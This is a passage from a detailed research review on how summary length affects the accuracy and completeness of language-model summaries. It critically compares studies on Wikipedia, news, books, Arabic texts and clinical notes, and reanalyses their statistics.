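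People also checked the claims in Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles by hand. Averaged over the source lengths, the articles supported 91% of the claims in the first fifth of the summary, then 88%, 85%, 84%, and 70% in the last. The shortfall was 16 points in the human check, three times the classifier's figure. The check covered one small model at one of the two summary lengths, so it can't show whether the drop is steeper in longer summaries.

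An example in the paper suggests what some of these errors are. The opening sentence about Sorribes Tormo gave her nationality, birthplace and date of birth, and all five of its claims scored 0.87 or more. The closing sentence praised her "unique blend of skill" and perseverance and called her an inspiration to other players, but the claim that she inspires current players scored 0.11. Many magazine profiles end with this kind of praise, and the prompt had encouraged it by specifying an "engaging" summary in a journalistic tone. A plainer prompt might have produced fewer such endings at any length.

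*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in summaries of several documents. Five models received two to ten news articles or conversations and listed in bullet points what these said about a given subtopic. After the third bullet point, accuracy declined. It rose over the first three because models tended to open with a broad remark. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash often finished with one or two "takeaway" points.

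Belem and colleagues define hallucination broadly. A judge compared each bullet point with a list of facts relevant to the subtopic and counted true statements about anything else as errors. This helps explain error rates of up to 45% for news and 75% for conversations. When the researchers checked the errors in the news summaries by hand, outright fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors. Between 9% and 37% were distortions of something in the source, and most of the rest were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. The finding about position is therefore mainly about relevance, though padding at the end of a list is a plausible cause of both irrelevant and unsupported statements.

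They also tested cutting summaries short. Keeping only the first five bullet points raised F1, a score that combines accuracy with coverage, by between 0.4 and 2.5 points for the three models they tried. The cut removed slightly more bad material than good. The gain is small and doesn't show that short summaries are better in general, because some of the removed bullet points were correct.

Another of their comparisons is weak evidence about length, because it also applied a stricter standard of correctness. When the prompt asked for only the information that several documents shared, the summaries became shorter but their error rate rose, by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Under that prompt, a correct statement found in only one document counted as wrong.

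#### Attention as an explanation

Yang and colleagues propose that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. As a summary grows, the model could give more weight to its own text and less to the source, and so drift from what the source says. In Llama's summaries, the attention weight for the final sentence was nearly three times that for the first and middle sentences. In Qwen's summaries, the three weights were about equal.

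They attribute Qwen's steadiness to sliding-window attention, which lets each token draw on only a fixed number of the tokens before it. When they turned it off, the shortfall in Qwen's last fifth rose by about three points on average, and by up to nine for some source lengths.

There are several reasons to doubt this account. The window was 16,000 tokens long, more than the article and summary together, so the model should have had access to all of the text, and it is unclear why switching the window off made any difference. The Gemma models also use a sliding window, of only 1,024 tokens, and their endings were as weak as Llama's. Qwen may not be an exception, because when a different classifier scored its long summaries, the last fifth was lowest, or tied for lowest, at six of the eight source lengths. The difference in attention between Llama and Qwen may be real, but two models are too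 few to link it to errors.

On news articles, support for Llama's summaries fell steadily from beginning to end, finishing below 60, whereas support for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. Summaries therefore don't have to end weakly. When a model summarized a 7,000-token article in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and then merged the summaries, the shortfall in the last fifth dropped from 10 points to 2, and the average score rose from 72 to 77. Writing several short summaries of short passages seems to have been easier for the model than writing one long summary of the whole article. This fits the attention account, but it would also happen if models simply do better with less text and with the relevant part close by.

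### A 50-word limit on Arabic summaries

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tested a 50-word limit on summaries of 100 Arabic texts. Six models summarized the texts without a limit, and five of the six summarized them again with it. Five models then acted as judges and labeled each summary accurate, inaccurate or not a summary. The share judged unfaithful fell from 7.20% without the limit to 5.04% with it, which the paper presents as a 30% improvement that needs no retraining.

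The Arabic-English model Jais-70B wrote summaries only in the unlimited condition. Excluding it, so that the same five models are compared in both conditions, changes the first figure slightly, to 7.28%. Separating the verdicts by judge changes the results much more. Each judge assessed 500 summaries in each condition, and the table shows how many it rated unfaithful.

| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
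|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 11 |
| Jais-70B | 89 | 91 |
| ALLaM (an Arabic model) | 16 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| All five | 182 | 126 |

The whole improvement comes from Llama, whose rate of unfaithful verdicts fell from 13.4% to 2.2% with the limit. The other four judges together gave 115 unfaithful verdicts without the limit and 115 with it. Llama may have detected a kind of error that the others missed and that the limit prevented, but it is at least as likely that it responded to something else about the summaries written without a limit, such as their format. The judges are very unlikely to have applied the same standard, since GPT-4o rated under 1% of the summaries unfaithful and Jais about 18%.

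Alotaibi and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0013). Their test treats the 3,000 verdicts without a limit and the 2,500 with one as independent observations, but these verdicts cover only 600 and 500 summaries, each judged five times. If a summary contains an obvious mistake, several judges will object to it, and the test will count the same mistake several times. If all five judges always agreed, the verdicts would hold no more information than 600 and 500 observations. The test statistic would then shrink from 3.21 to about 1.4, and the *p*-value would be about 0.15. That correction is too harsh because the judges often disagreed. However, the summaries all came from the same 100 texts, and a confusing text can cause several models to make mistakes, which makes the observations even less independent.

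A proper test would compare the two conditions text by text, and it might show a clearer effect because each text would serve as its own control. It still couldn't establish whether the result would hold for other judges, because one of these five accounts for almost all of the improvement.

Even if the fall is real, it does not show that short summaries have higher precision. A judge gave one verdict on each whole summary, so the figure is a summary-level error rate, which falls when summaries contain fewer claims even if each claim is as risky as before. By the formula for at least one error, halving the number of claims would by itself lower the rate from 7.28% to about 3.7%, a larger fall than the one observed. Without counts of claims, we cannot tell whether the error rate per claim fell, stayed the same, or rose.

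The paper acknowledges that shorter summaries leave less room for error, but argues that this doesn't explain the whole effect, partly because some models, such as Jais-70B, became less faithful under the limit. But the figures it gives for Jais, 15.67% and 18.2%, are the shares of summaries that Jais rated unfaithful when acting as a judge, and Jais wrote no summaries under the limit.

Another reason for caution is that the texts were apparently only 500 to 700 characters long, or around 100 words. Even without a length limit, a summary of such a short text can't be very long, so the limit may not have shortened the summaries much.

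Shorter answers had the same advantage in newer work on question answering. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared a model's concise and verbose answers based on retrieved documents, with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 50 answers in each condition. The concise answers had the higher raw score for faithfulness, but the verbose ones scored higher after a statistical correction for length. The paper concludes that the concise answers seemed more faithful because they contained fewer claims to check.

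Correcting for length makes sense when comparing how carefully two systems use their documents. But a reader who asks for a fuller answer also gets the extra length, so the raw score is closer to what they will experience. The correction also depends on the assumption that length affects concise and verbose answers in the same way, which is hard to check when the two groups barely overlap in length.

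### Writing from memory

The best-controlled experiment on length did not give the model a source text to summarize. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. They chose GPT-4o because it follows length instructions well. As the requested length increased, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

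Although the second fall is much smaller in percentage points, the share of wrong claims grew by around two thirds in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% in biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% elsewhere. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, so its error rate was about as high as that of the longest biographies. If its mistakes are equally common at every length, accuracy still declines as length increases, but the exact size of the decline is less certain.

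What sets this study apart is that it tests three possible causes separately.

Tests found little sign of error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. In the test with a falsified opening sentence, even the sentence right after it was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% normally.

A model might lose accuracy just because it has already written a lot. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a section of varying length on a person's early life, then a section of about 200 words on their career, and scored only the career section. Its precision barely changed, from 92.5% after about 100 words of early life to 92.3% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision in the second also barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.8%.

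Facts exhaustion is the idea that a model uses its most reliable facts first. To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o write either 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. The topics and total length were the same in both conditions. Precision was higher with two topics in all three pairings. For early life and career, it was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one, and for early life and personal life, it was 85.4% and 82.5%.

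This last test is the most informative, because it separates length from depth. Texts of 400 words were less accurate when they had to be entirely about a person's childhood, but only by two to three points. Running out of knowledge may not be the only reason longer texts contain errors. In one of the paper's examples, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly says that he served as Chief Justice of a high court from February 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly says that he rose to that office in 2009. GPT-4o had not run out of knowledge about this appointment, since it gave the right year in the shorter text.

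How much of this applies to summaries depends on the cause. Error propagation could still matter if a model confuses two people in the source, a kind of mistake that Zhao and colleagues did not test.

Their result on long context is only partly reassuring, because the model had written at most about 500 words. The experiment didn't test whether a model summarizing a 6,000-word article can keep finding facts in it as the summary grows. Yang and colleagues obtained an improvement by splitting articles into pieces, which suggests that distance from the source may matter, even if the amount of text already written doesn't.

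Facts exhaustion in the strict sense shouldn't occur while the source still has unused facts, but something like it could happen when a summary covers only a small part of the source. A model asked for 400 words about one paragraph of a report, like a model asked for 400 words about somebody's childhood, would have to pad or infer. If so, a long summary of the whole source should contain fewer errors than an equally long summary of one part. Repeating the one-topic and two-topic comparison with a supplied document would test this directly.

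### How large the effect is

These studies use different measures and different ranges of length, so their results are easier to compare as the change per doubling in length. The table shows this change where the actual lengths are known or the models had clear instructions about length. For the Wikipedia articles, it uses only the 7,000-token sources, which are the ones with published word counts.

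| Model and task | Change in length | Change in score | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia articles | 172 to 925 words | −8.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Wikipedia articles | 153 to 751 words | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia articles | 279 to 834 words | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mixed long documents | 5% to 20% of source | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed long documents | 5% to 20% of source | −2.4 | −1.2 |
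| GPT-4o-mini, mixed long documents | 5% to 20% of source | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, biographies from memory | 100 to 500 words | −4.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o, other subjects from memory | 100 to 500 words | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Only the last two rows are strictly measures of precision. The others are average classifier scores, which understated how bad the worst passages were in the one human check. The lack of any change for government reports also deserves some weight. With those reservations, the experiments support a loss of between zero and about three points per doubling of length, most typically one or two. None of them comes close to showing that accuracy collapses in long summaries.

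The models all date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models may lose less accuracy when asked for longer summaries, or they may start out more accurate and lose just as much, but the evidence doesn't show which.

A modest loss of precision can still mean many more errors. Suppose a model makes 20 claims per hundred words, and its precision falls two points each time the length doubles, from 96% at 100 words to 90% at 800. The 100-word summary has 20 claims, of which 0.8 are wrong on average. The 800-word summary has 160, of which 16 are wrong. The longer summary therefore has 7.5 times as many correct claims and 20 times as many false ones.

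The six models' scores for standard summaries of Wikipedia articles also differed by about two points at most, from 84 to 86. A model that writes twice as much as the others could therefore drop from first place to last without being any worse at summarizing.

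## Comparisons across models and human writers

The models and people that include the most in their summaries don't usually make the most errors. In several comparisons, the same writers do better than the others on both accuracy and coverage. Any one of them could still become less accurate when it writes more.

### Human summaries against five recent models

Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. The human summaries came with the datasets and included editors' synopses of the novels, news articles about the scientific papers, abstracts of the papers presented in the talks, and the EU's official summaries of the laws.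 For each dataset, all five models received the same detailed prompt. It set no word limit, but the researchers capped every summary at 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words.

For 1,820 of the sources, three crowd workers saw all six summaries in random order, without being told who or what had written them. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the six. To qualify, applicants had to give ratings close to an expert's on 20 test samples, and 167 of 787 did.

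The human summaries scored modestly higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude beat the human writers by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Overall, the human summary ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

When the five models acted as judges, they preferred the human summaries slightly more often than people did. The researchers excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. Including those ratings reduced the human writers' lead over Claude on faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26.

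The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources. The reported gap is 3 to 20 percentage points of the source's length, but the exact size is doubtful. For a novel of 100,000 characters, even 3 points would be 3,000 characters, which is more than 1,024 tokens of Chinese would normally hold. The direction of the gap is more believable, since it was the same in all five datasets.

The human writers conveyed more of what mattered in fewer words, and raters found fewer faults in their summaries. This may be partly because their sentences had a more complex structure and more modifiers per noun, which fits more information into the same space. Liu and colleagues don't publish the number of claims in each summary, though, so the human summaries may have contained more or fewer claims than the models' summaries.

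The raters may have guessed which summary was human. Five of the six candidates came from language models, whose style is rather uniform according to the paper, so the sixth could have stood out. The models may also have seen the published human summaries in training. To rule that out, 81 crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries without AI tools, 24 for each dataset. With these summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in every dataset. On faithfulness for scientific papers, for example, it rose from 0.37 to 0.45. The crowd workers had two hours for each source, too little for most people to read a novel of 100,000 characters, so the result for the longest novels is hard to interpret.

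Two smaller tests in the paper bear on whether greater coverage comes with lower accuracy. The first divided the scientific papers into three groups by length. Model judges rated the human summaries above the model summaries by 0.18 on informativeness for the shortest papers and by 0.54 for the longest. The gap in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. Since the models fell further behind on both measures, the pattern looks more like difficulty with long sources than a tradeoff between accuracy and coverage.

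In the second test, the models first listed the three to five most important claims in the source, with evidence for each, and then wrote from that list. People preferred the human summary on faithfulness 65% of the time, down from 68%, and on informativeness 66% of the time, down from 71%. When a model checked and revised its own draft, the figures were 64% and 69%. These falls mean that the models did better on coverage as well as accuracy, although the paper suggests that revision made them drop uncertain material, which reduced coverage somewhat. The test used only 120 sources, and changes this small could be noise.

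#### Checking against the source or against the web

Liu and colleagues also ran four automatic tools that split each summary into claims and look for evidence. In the main test, the tools could use the source and web pages, and the human summaries scored 4 to 13 percentage points higher on average. They then switched off the web search. The table gives the resulting scores, roughly the percentage of claims that the source supports.

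| Source | Human summaries | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84.3 | 78.0 | +6.3 |
| Scientific papers | 68.9 | 74.1 | −5.2 |
| News articles | 81.6 | 75.1 | +6.5 |
| Conference talks | 79.8 | 73.4 | +6.4 |
| EU laws | 85.0 | 78.7 | +6.3 |

The models outperformed the human writers only on scientific papers, where background the writers added counts as unsupported. The models' prompt for these papers also invited explanations of technical terms, whereas the other four prompts forbade outside information.

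The human score recovered once the tools could search the web again, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the additions were mostly sound. That is plausible, but the human summaries of these papers are news articles, which are also on the web. A tool that searches for evidence of a journalist's claim might find the journalist's own article, or another outlet's copy, and mark the claim as supported. The paper describes no step that removes such pages.

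The lead on conference talks is doubtful for a different reason. The models received the video and the transcript and were told to use the slides, but the tools checked their claims against the transcript alone. A number that a model correctly read off a slide would count as unsupported. The human "summary" is the abstract of the underlying paper, which wasn't based on the talk.

Neither problem explains the remaining lead of about six points on novels, news and laws. The absolute scores are still somewhat doubtful. On average, between 73% and 79% of the models' claims were rated as supported, while Zhou and colleagues found 96.4% for the older GPT-5 on conversations. Some of that difference must come from harder sources, but the tools probably also rejected many claims that the source supports.

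#### Details that the human abstract left out

As a demonstration, Liu and colleagues had each of the five models write a 100- to 200-word abstract of their paper. They found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven and named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. Gemini called one of the checking tools FactCheck instead of FaStFact. Qwen made up a range of scores for another tool.

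All eight errors are in details that the authors' own abstract leaves out. The authors wrote "corpus-level linguistic analysis" without saying how many measures it used, so they couldn't get the number wrong. If human summaries are often like this, they may be more accurate partly because they are less specific, not because their writers took more care. But this is only one paper, and raters elsewhere found the human summaries more informative, so their writers can't simply have been vague.

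One of the eight is also debatable. Gemini wrote that models' ratings of their own summaries mainly inflate scores for informativeness and faithfulness, and the authors marked this as wrong. By the paper's figures, counting those ratings reduced the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness and by 0.06 to 0.08 on each of the other three qualities, so Gemini's claim was right about faithfulness but not about informativeness. Fine details are harder to check as well as harder to get right.

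#### When human summaries lose

Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite for conversations, which are missing from the five datasets above. Human reference summaries scored far below the leading models and even below the weakest small model. A likely reason is that people who summarize chats and phone calls for a dataset often write only a sentence or two, which cannot cover a list of 15 key facts. An EU official summarizing a directive has a different job. Human summaries therefore vary in quality and detail, and whether they beat models' summaries depends on who wrote them and for what purpose.

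### Claims per reference fact

Jafari and colleagues calculate the ratio of an answer's claims to reference facts, which a language model extracts from retrieved documents. This ratio helps show what extra claims add. If an answer makes five claims per reference fact, some may cover a reference fact, others may be true but peripheral, and the rest may be wrong.

The researchers tested six models on three sets of open-ended requests, none of which came with a source to summarize. The table covers one of these sets, LongFact, from which they drew 200 questions on a wide range of topics. The questions have an average of 7.4 reference facts each, and recall is the share of those facts that an answer includes.

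| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

The paper's discussion of these results mistakenly says that GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 44.4%. In the tables, GPT-4o-mini has the highest precision and the highest F1 score, 36.8%. The 44.4% figure is Gemini's recall.

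Gemini's extra claims achieved very little. With 7.4 reference facts per question, its answers averaged about 60 claims and GPT-4o-mini's about 38. If the average precision applies to those totals, Gemini made about 17 supported claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 15. Some 21 additional claims thus brought roughly two more supported ones, and they covered only about an eighth of one additional reference fact. (The two models wrote different answers, so this doesn't show that Gemini would have matched GPT-4o-mini by stopping after 38 claims.)

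On biographies, Gemini had the highest precision (14.1%) and recall (10.9%), compared with 13.3% and 9.1% for GPT-4o-mini. It again made more claims per reference fact, 3.1 compared with 2.5. The two models therefore show a trade-off between precision and recall on another set of requests but not on biographies.

The 14% precision for biographies is very low compared with the result from Zhao and colleagues, who also checked biographies of 183 people and found over 90% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a stronger model than any of these six, but the main reason for the gap is the standard of evidence. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the passages they had retrieved backed it up, so a true statement missing from those passages counted against the model just as an invented one did. Most of the claims that failed were missing from the evidence rather than contradicted by it.

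This standard probably penalizes detailed answers more. A few retrieved pages about a scientist will nearly always give her field and main discovery, but may not name her doctoral supervisor. If they don't, a model that correctly names the supervisor still loses precision. Some of Gemini's loss on LongFact may therefore reflect gaps in the evidence, but the published figures don't show how much.

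### Two comparisons from 2024

In older studies, people checked the summaries by hand, which avoids some of these problems. The models are long out of date, but the relation between accuracy and coverage is still informative.

For the *UniSumEval* benchmark, Lee and colleagues had nine models summarize 225 texts from nine fields, including news, medical papers and meetings. People then checked every sentence for errors and compared every summary with a list of key facts. Faithfulness in this table is the percentage of sentences without an error, so it isn't directly comparable with precision calculated from individual claims.

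| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 80.4 | 34.1 |
| Phi-2 | 81.2 | 34.0 |
| BART Large | 84.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.8 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.2 | 56.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.8 | 66.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 97.4 | 50.4 |

The least accurate models also left out the most. Claude 2.1 was the exception to this pattern, with the highest faithfulness but only middling completeness. It was 0.6 points more faithful than GPT-4 Turbo and 16 points less complete. A ranking by faithfulness alone would put Claude 2.1 first, though few readers would knowingly give up that much completeness for so small a gain in faithfulness.

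The researchers chose texts on which at least one of the nine models seemed to have made an error, so all nine probably look somewhat worse than they would on ordinary texts.

Among texts other than dialogues, average completeness was 67.0% for short sources and 31.7% for long ones, while faithfulness was nearly the same, at 92.1% and 93.1%. Government reports were about nine times as long as news articles, but their summaries were only about one and a half times as long as the news summaries. The models left more out when they summarized long sources, and a measure of accuracy doesn't capture omissions.

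In the second study, *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used whole books. They hired 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. For 26 of these books, the readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries by five models and commented on each summary as a whole.

| Model | Claims per summary | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
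| Claude 3 Opus | 22.9 | 90.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.2 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | 26.2 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27.5 | 68.7% | 65.4% |

The last column gives the share of summaries whose reader complained that something important was missing. It is not a completeness score, since one large gap counts the same as ten small ones. The comments were also free-form, so a reader may have noticed an omission without mentioning it.

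Claude 3 Opus wrote the most accurate and most complete summaries. It made about as many claims as GPT-3.5 Turbo but got far more of them right, and fewer readers found anything missing. Mixtral made the most claims and was the least faithful, but GPT-4 made nearly as many and was much more faithful, so the results don't fit the idea that more detail means less accuracy. Vagueness didn't keep the weaker models from making errors either. Readers called 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and by Mixtral vague or generic, and none of Claude's.

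Kim and colleagues also ran the models under different conditions. Three models summarized each book in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and merged the partial summaries. GPT-4 Turbo took in up to 100,000 tokens at once, and Claude took in up to 180,000, often enough for a whole novel. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

### Error counts and error rates

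Of these studies, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines length most directly. Annotators marked every unsupported passage in nearly 18,000 responses by six models, which had summarized news, answered questions from supplied passages, or described businesses from structured data. The researchers sorted the responses to each task into three equal groups by length. Longer responses generally contained more unsupported passages.

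That is a count per response, not a rate. Their totals for two kinds of news show how much a count and a rate can differ.

| News articles | Average summary | Unsupported passages per summary | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 124 words | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Recent news from another outlet | 89 words | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The longer summaries contained more unsupported passages per summary but slightly fewer per hundred words. (The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.) The articles also differed, so this doesn't show that greater length lowers the rate of unsupported passages.

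The length groups also mixed all six models together. If the less accurate models wrote more, longer responses would contain more errors even if length had no effect on any single model. For news summaries, the choice of model mattered far more than length. The models' average lengths, calculated from their error totals and rates, were very roughly 90 to 130 words, but their error rates differed much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.05 unsupported passages per hundred words and Mistral 7B had 0.86, about 17 times as many, although Mistral's summaries were if anything a little shorter.

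Niu and colleagues also found that errors in news summaries and in answers to questions came disproportionately near the end. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern within individual models, so it probably does not result from combining data from different models.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Each study tests so few models that adding or removing one or two can reverse the conclusion. Across all six models that Jafari and colleagues tested on LongFact, the correlation between the claim-to-fact ratio and precision is −0.80, so models that said more tended to be less accurate. Without Gemini, which made many claims, the correlation is +0.54.

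In the results from Lee and colleagues, the correlation between faithfulness and completeness is +0.88 across all nine models, but −0.36 among the five with a faithfulness above 95%. Five models are too few for the second figure to mean much, but the change has a natural explanation. The full set includes very weak models that do badly on both measures, so differences in ability outweigh differences in caution. Among models of similar ability, differences in caution are easier to see, as with Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo. The same applies to a benchmark that compares only the best current models.

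Besides ability and summary length, models differ in whether they favor bullet points or prose, how readily they add background, and how they interpret a plain request for a summary. One model may take "summarize this" to mean a paragraph and another a page. A prompt can also suit one model better than another. When Liu and colleagues replaced their detailed prompts with a single sentence, people preferred the human summaries on faithfulness 74% of the time, up from 68%, so the models' accuracy relative to human writers depended partly on the prompt.

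*FaithBench* plots hallucination rate against summary length but warns that the relation is hard to study because different models write summaries of different lengths. Adjusting for length statistically wouldn't solve the problem when each model's summaries all fall within their own narrow range of lengths. Asking every model for summaries of several lengths would solve it by making the ranges overlap.

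## Invented and omitted facts in clinical summaries

An invented diagnosis and a missing allergy can both harm a patient, so clinical studies often count omissions as well as unsupported statements. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary at least partly because researchers count different things.

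### The same model at 1.47% and 42%

The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of medical consultations, most of them staged for research. Pairs of doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. They found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support, and 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) held relevant information that the note left out.

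*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. The model turned the clinician's note on each visit into a discharge summary, which tells the patient's next doctor what happened. Reviewers found a hallucination in 42% of the summaries and an omission in 47%.

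Dividing the errors in each study by the number of summaries makes the results easier to compare.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published hallucination rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 42% of summaries |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Published omission rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 47% of summaries |
| Omissions per summary | 3.8 | 0.64 |

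The two hallucination rates are close. The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged 29 sentences, so a low rate per sentence still affects many notes. One unsuccessful prompt produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. If the rest were spread randomly across the other 425 notes, about 31% of all the notes contained at least one hallucination.

Both studies used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the model explains little of the remaining gap, and the task explains more. The San Francisco hospital had removed identifying details from its notes, and 15 of the 48 hallucinations were GPT-4's guesses at the missing words. Many others were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return, which often appear in discharge summaries but weren't in these notes. When Williams and colleagues excluded the guesses and the follow-up advice, the share of summaries with no errors or omissions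 rose from 33% to 47%.

A difference in definitions has the opposite effect. Asgari and colleagues counted statements that contradicted the note as hallucinations, whereas Williams and colleagues counted them separately, as inaccuracies, and found 10. Under the broader definition, the emergency summaries would have averaged 0.58 hallucinations each instead of 0.48.

The study with the much lower published omission rate found six times as many omissions per summary as the other. Its rate is the number of omissions divided by the number of sentences in the transcript, about 110 on average, including small talk that no note would mention. If a patient takes three sentences to describe a cough and the note leaves it out, that can count as three omissions. Williams and colleagues' reviewers instead checked ten aspects of each visit, such as laboratory results, and their source was already a clinician's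 condensed account. Neither rate is calculated as a share of key facts, so neither can be converted into a measure of completeness.

Williams and colleagues also tested the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its summaries were longer than GPT-4's (a median of 370 words versus 235) but no more complete. Half of the GPT-3.5 summaries omitted something relevant, 64% contained a hallucination, and 36% contradicted the note. As in the comparisons outside medicine, the weaker model did worse on both kinds of error.

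### Changing the prompt

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to improve the prompt. The table shows the number of errors in 25 notes before and after four changes, so we can see whether a change that reduced omissions also increased hallucinations.

| Change | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| From the original prompt to one with new style rules | Slightly more, mostly minor | Fewer |
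| From an earlier structured prompt to the same new prompt | Major ones fell from 4 to 1 | 138 to 84 |
| From the earlier structured prompt to extracting facts before writing | 9 to 54 | 138 to 235 |
| Revising a prompt that produced notes in a fixed data format | 4 to 3 | 191 to 54 |

Only the first change moved the two kinds of error in opposite directions. In the others, they rose or fell together.

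The successful revisions added style rules that required GPT-4 to be "highly detailed", keep quantities, give the dose and frequency of every drug, and record symptoms that the patient denied having. The rules also required it to be "ultra-concise", so it had to fit more facts into fewer words. Omissions fell sharply, with at most a few extra minor hallucinations.

Both kinds of error were much more common in an experiment where GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. Anything lost or garbled in the first step was probably hard to recover in the second.

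The fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could be due to chance. The researchers also kept revising their prompts on largely the same transcripts, so the best prompts may do worse on new ones. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and they started from the prompts used in its product.

The overall rates of 1.47% and 3.45% therefore combine results from good and bad prompts. They also appear to include one set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison.

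### Comparisons with doctors

Those clinicians' summaries contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Other studies have also found that models' summaries are less complete than doctors' and usually no more accurate.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* tested newer models on hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. Doctors' records averaged 0.68 omissions, compared with 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Fabrications were about equally common, at 0.28 per record for doctors, 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and 0.26 for DeepSeek. The models also made more errors when reporting information that was available, with 0.62 per record for GPT-5.1 and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.42 for doctors.

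*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by doctors and which by models. They rated the models' summaries lower on completeness, about the same on correctness and higher on conciseness. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the models'. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and found that the models' summaries were more concise than the doctors' but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors.

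Doctors, then, can include more than a model does without inventing more.

### What volunteered comments can establish

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool from the software company Epic that was already part of a hospital's record system and used GPT-4 to summarize a patient's earlier notes. Ten physicians tried it on recent patient records, rated the summaries, and added optional written comments to 147 of them. Forty-six comments mentioned missing information, five mentioned a hallucination or other mistake, and 71 contained praise.

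The comments show that the tool left out information physicians wanted, even when it had access to it. One physician noticed that a summary didn't mention preparations for a kidney transplant, which were in one of the notes the tool had summarized. Twenty-seven comments concerned technical limits, mainly the cap of 8,192 tokens on input and output together, which sometimes left room for only two notes. Newer models can read far more, so that problem may have shrunk.

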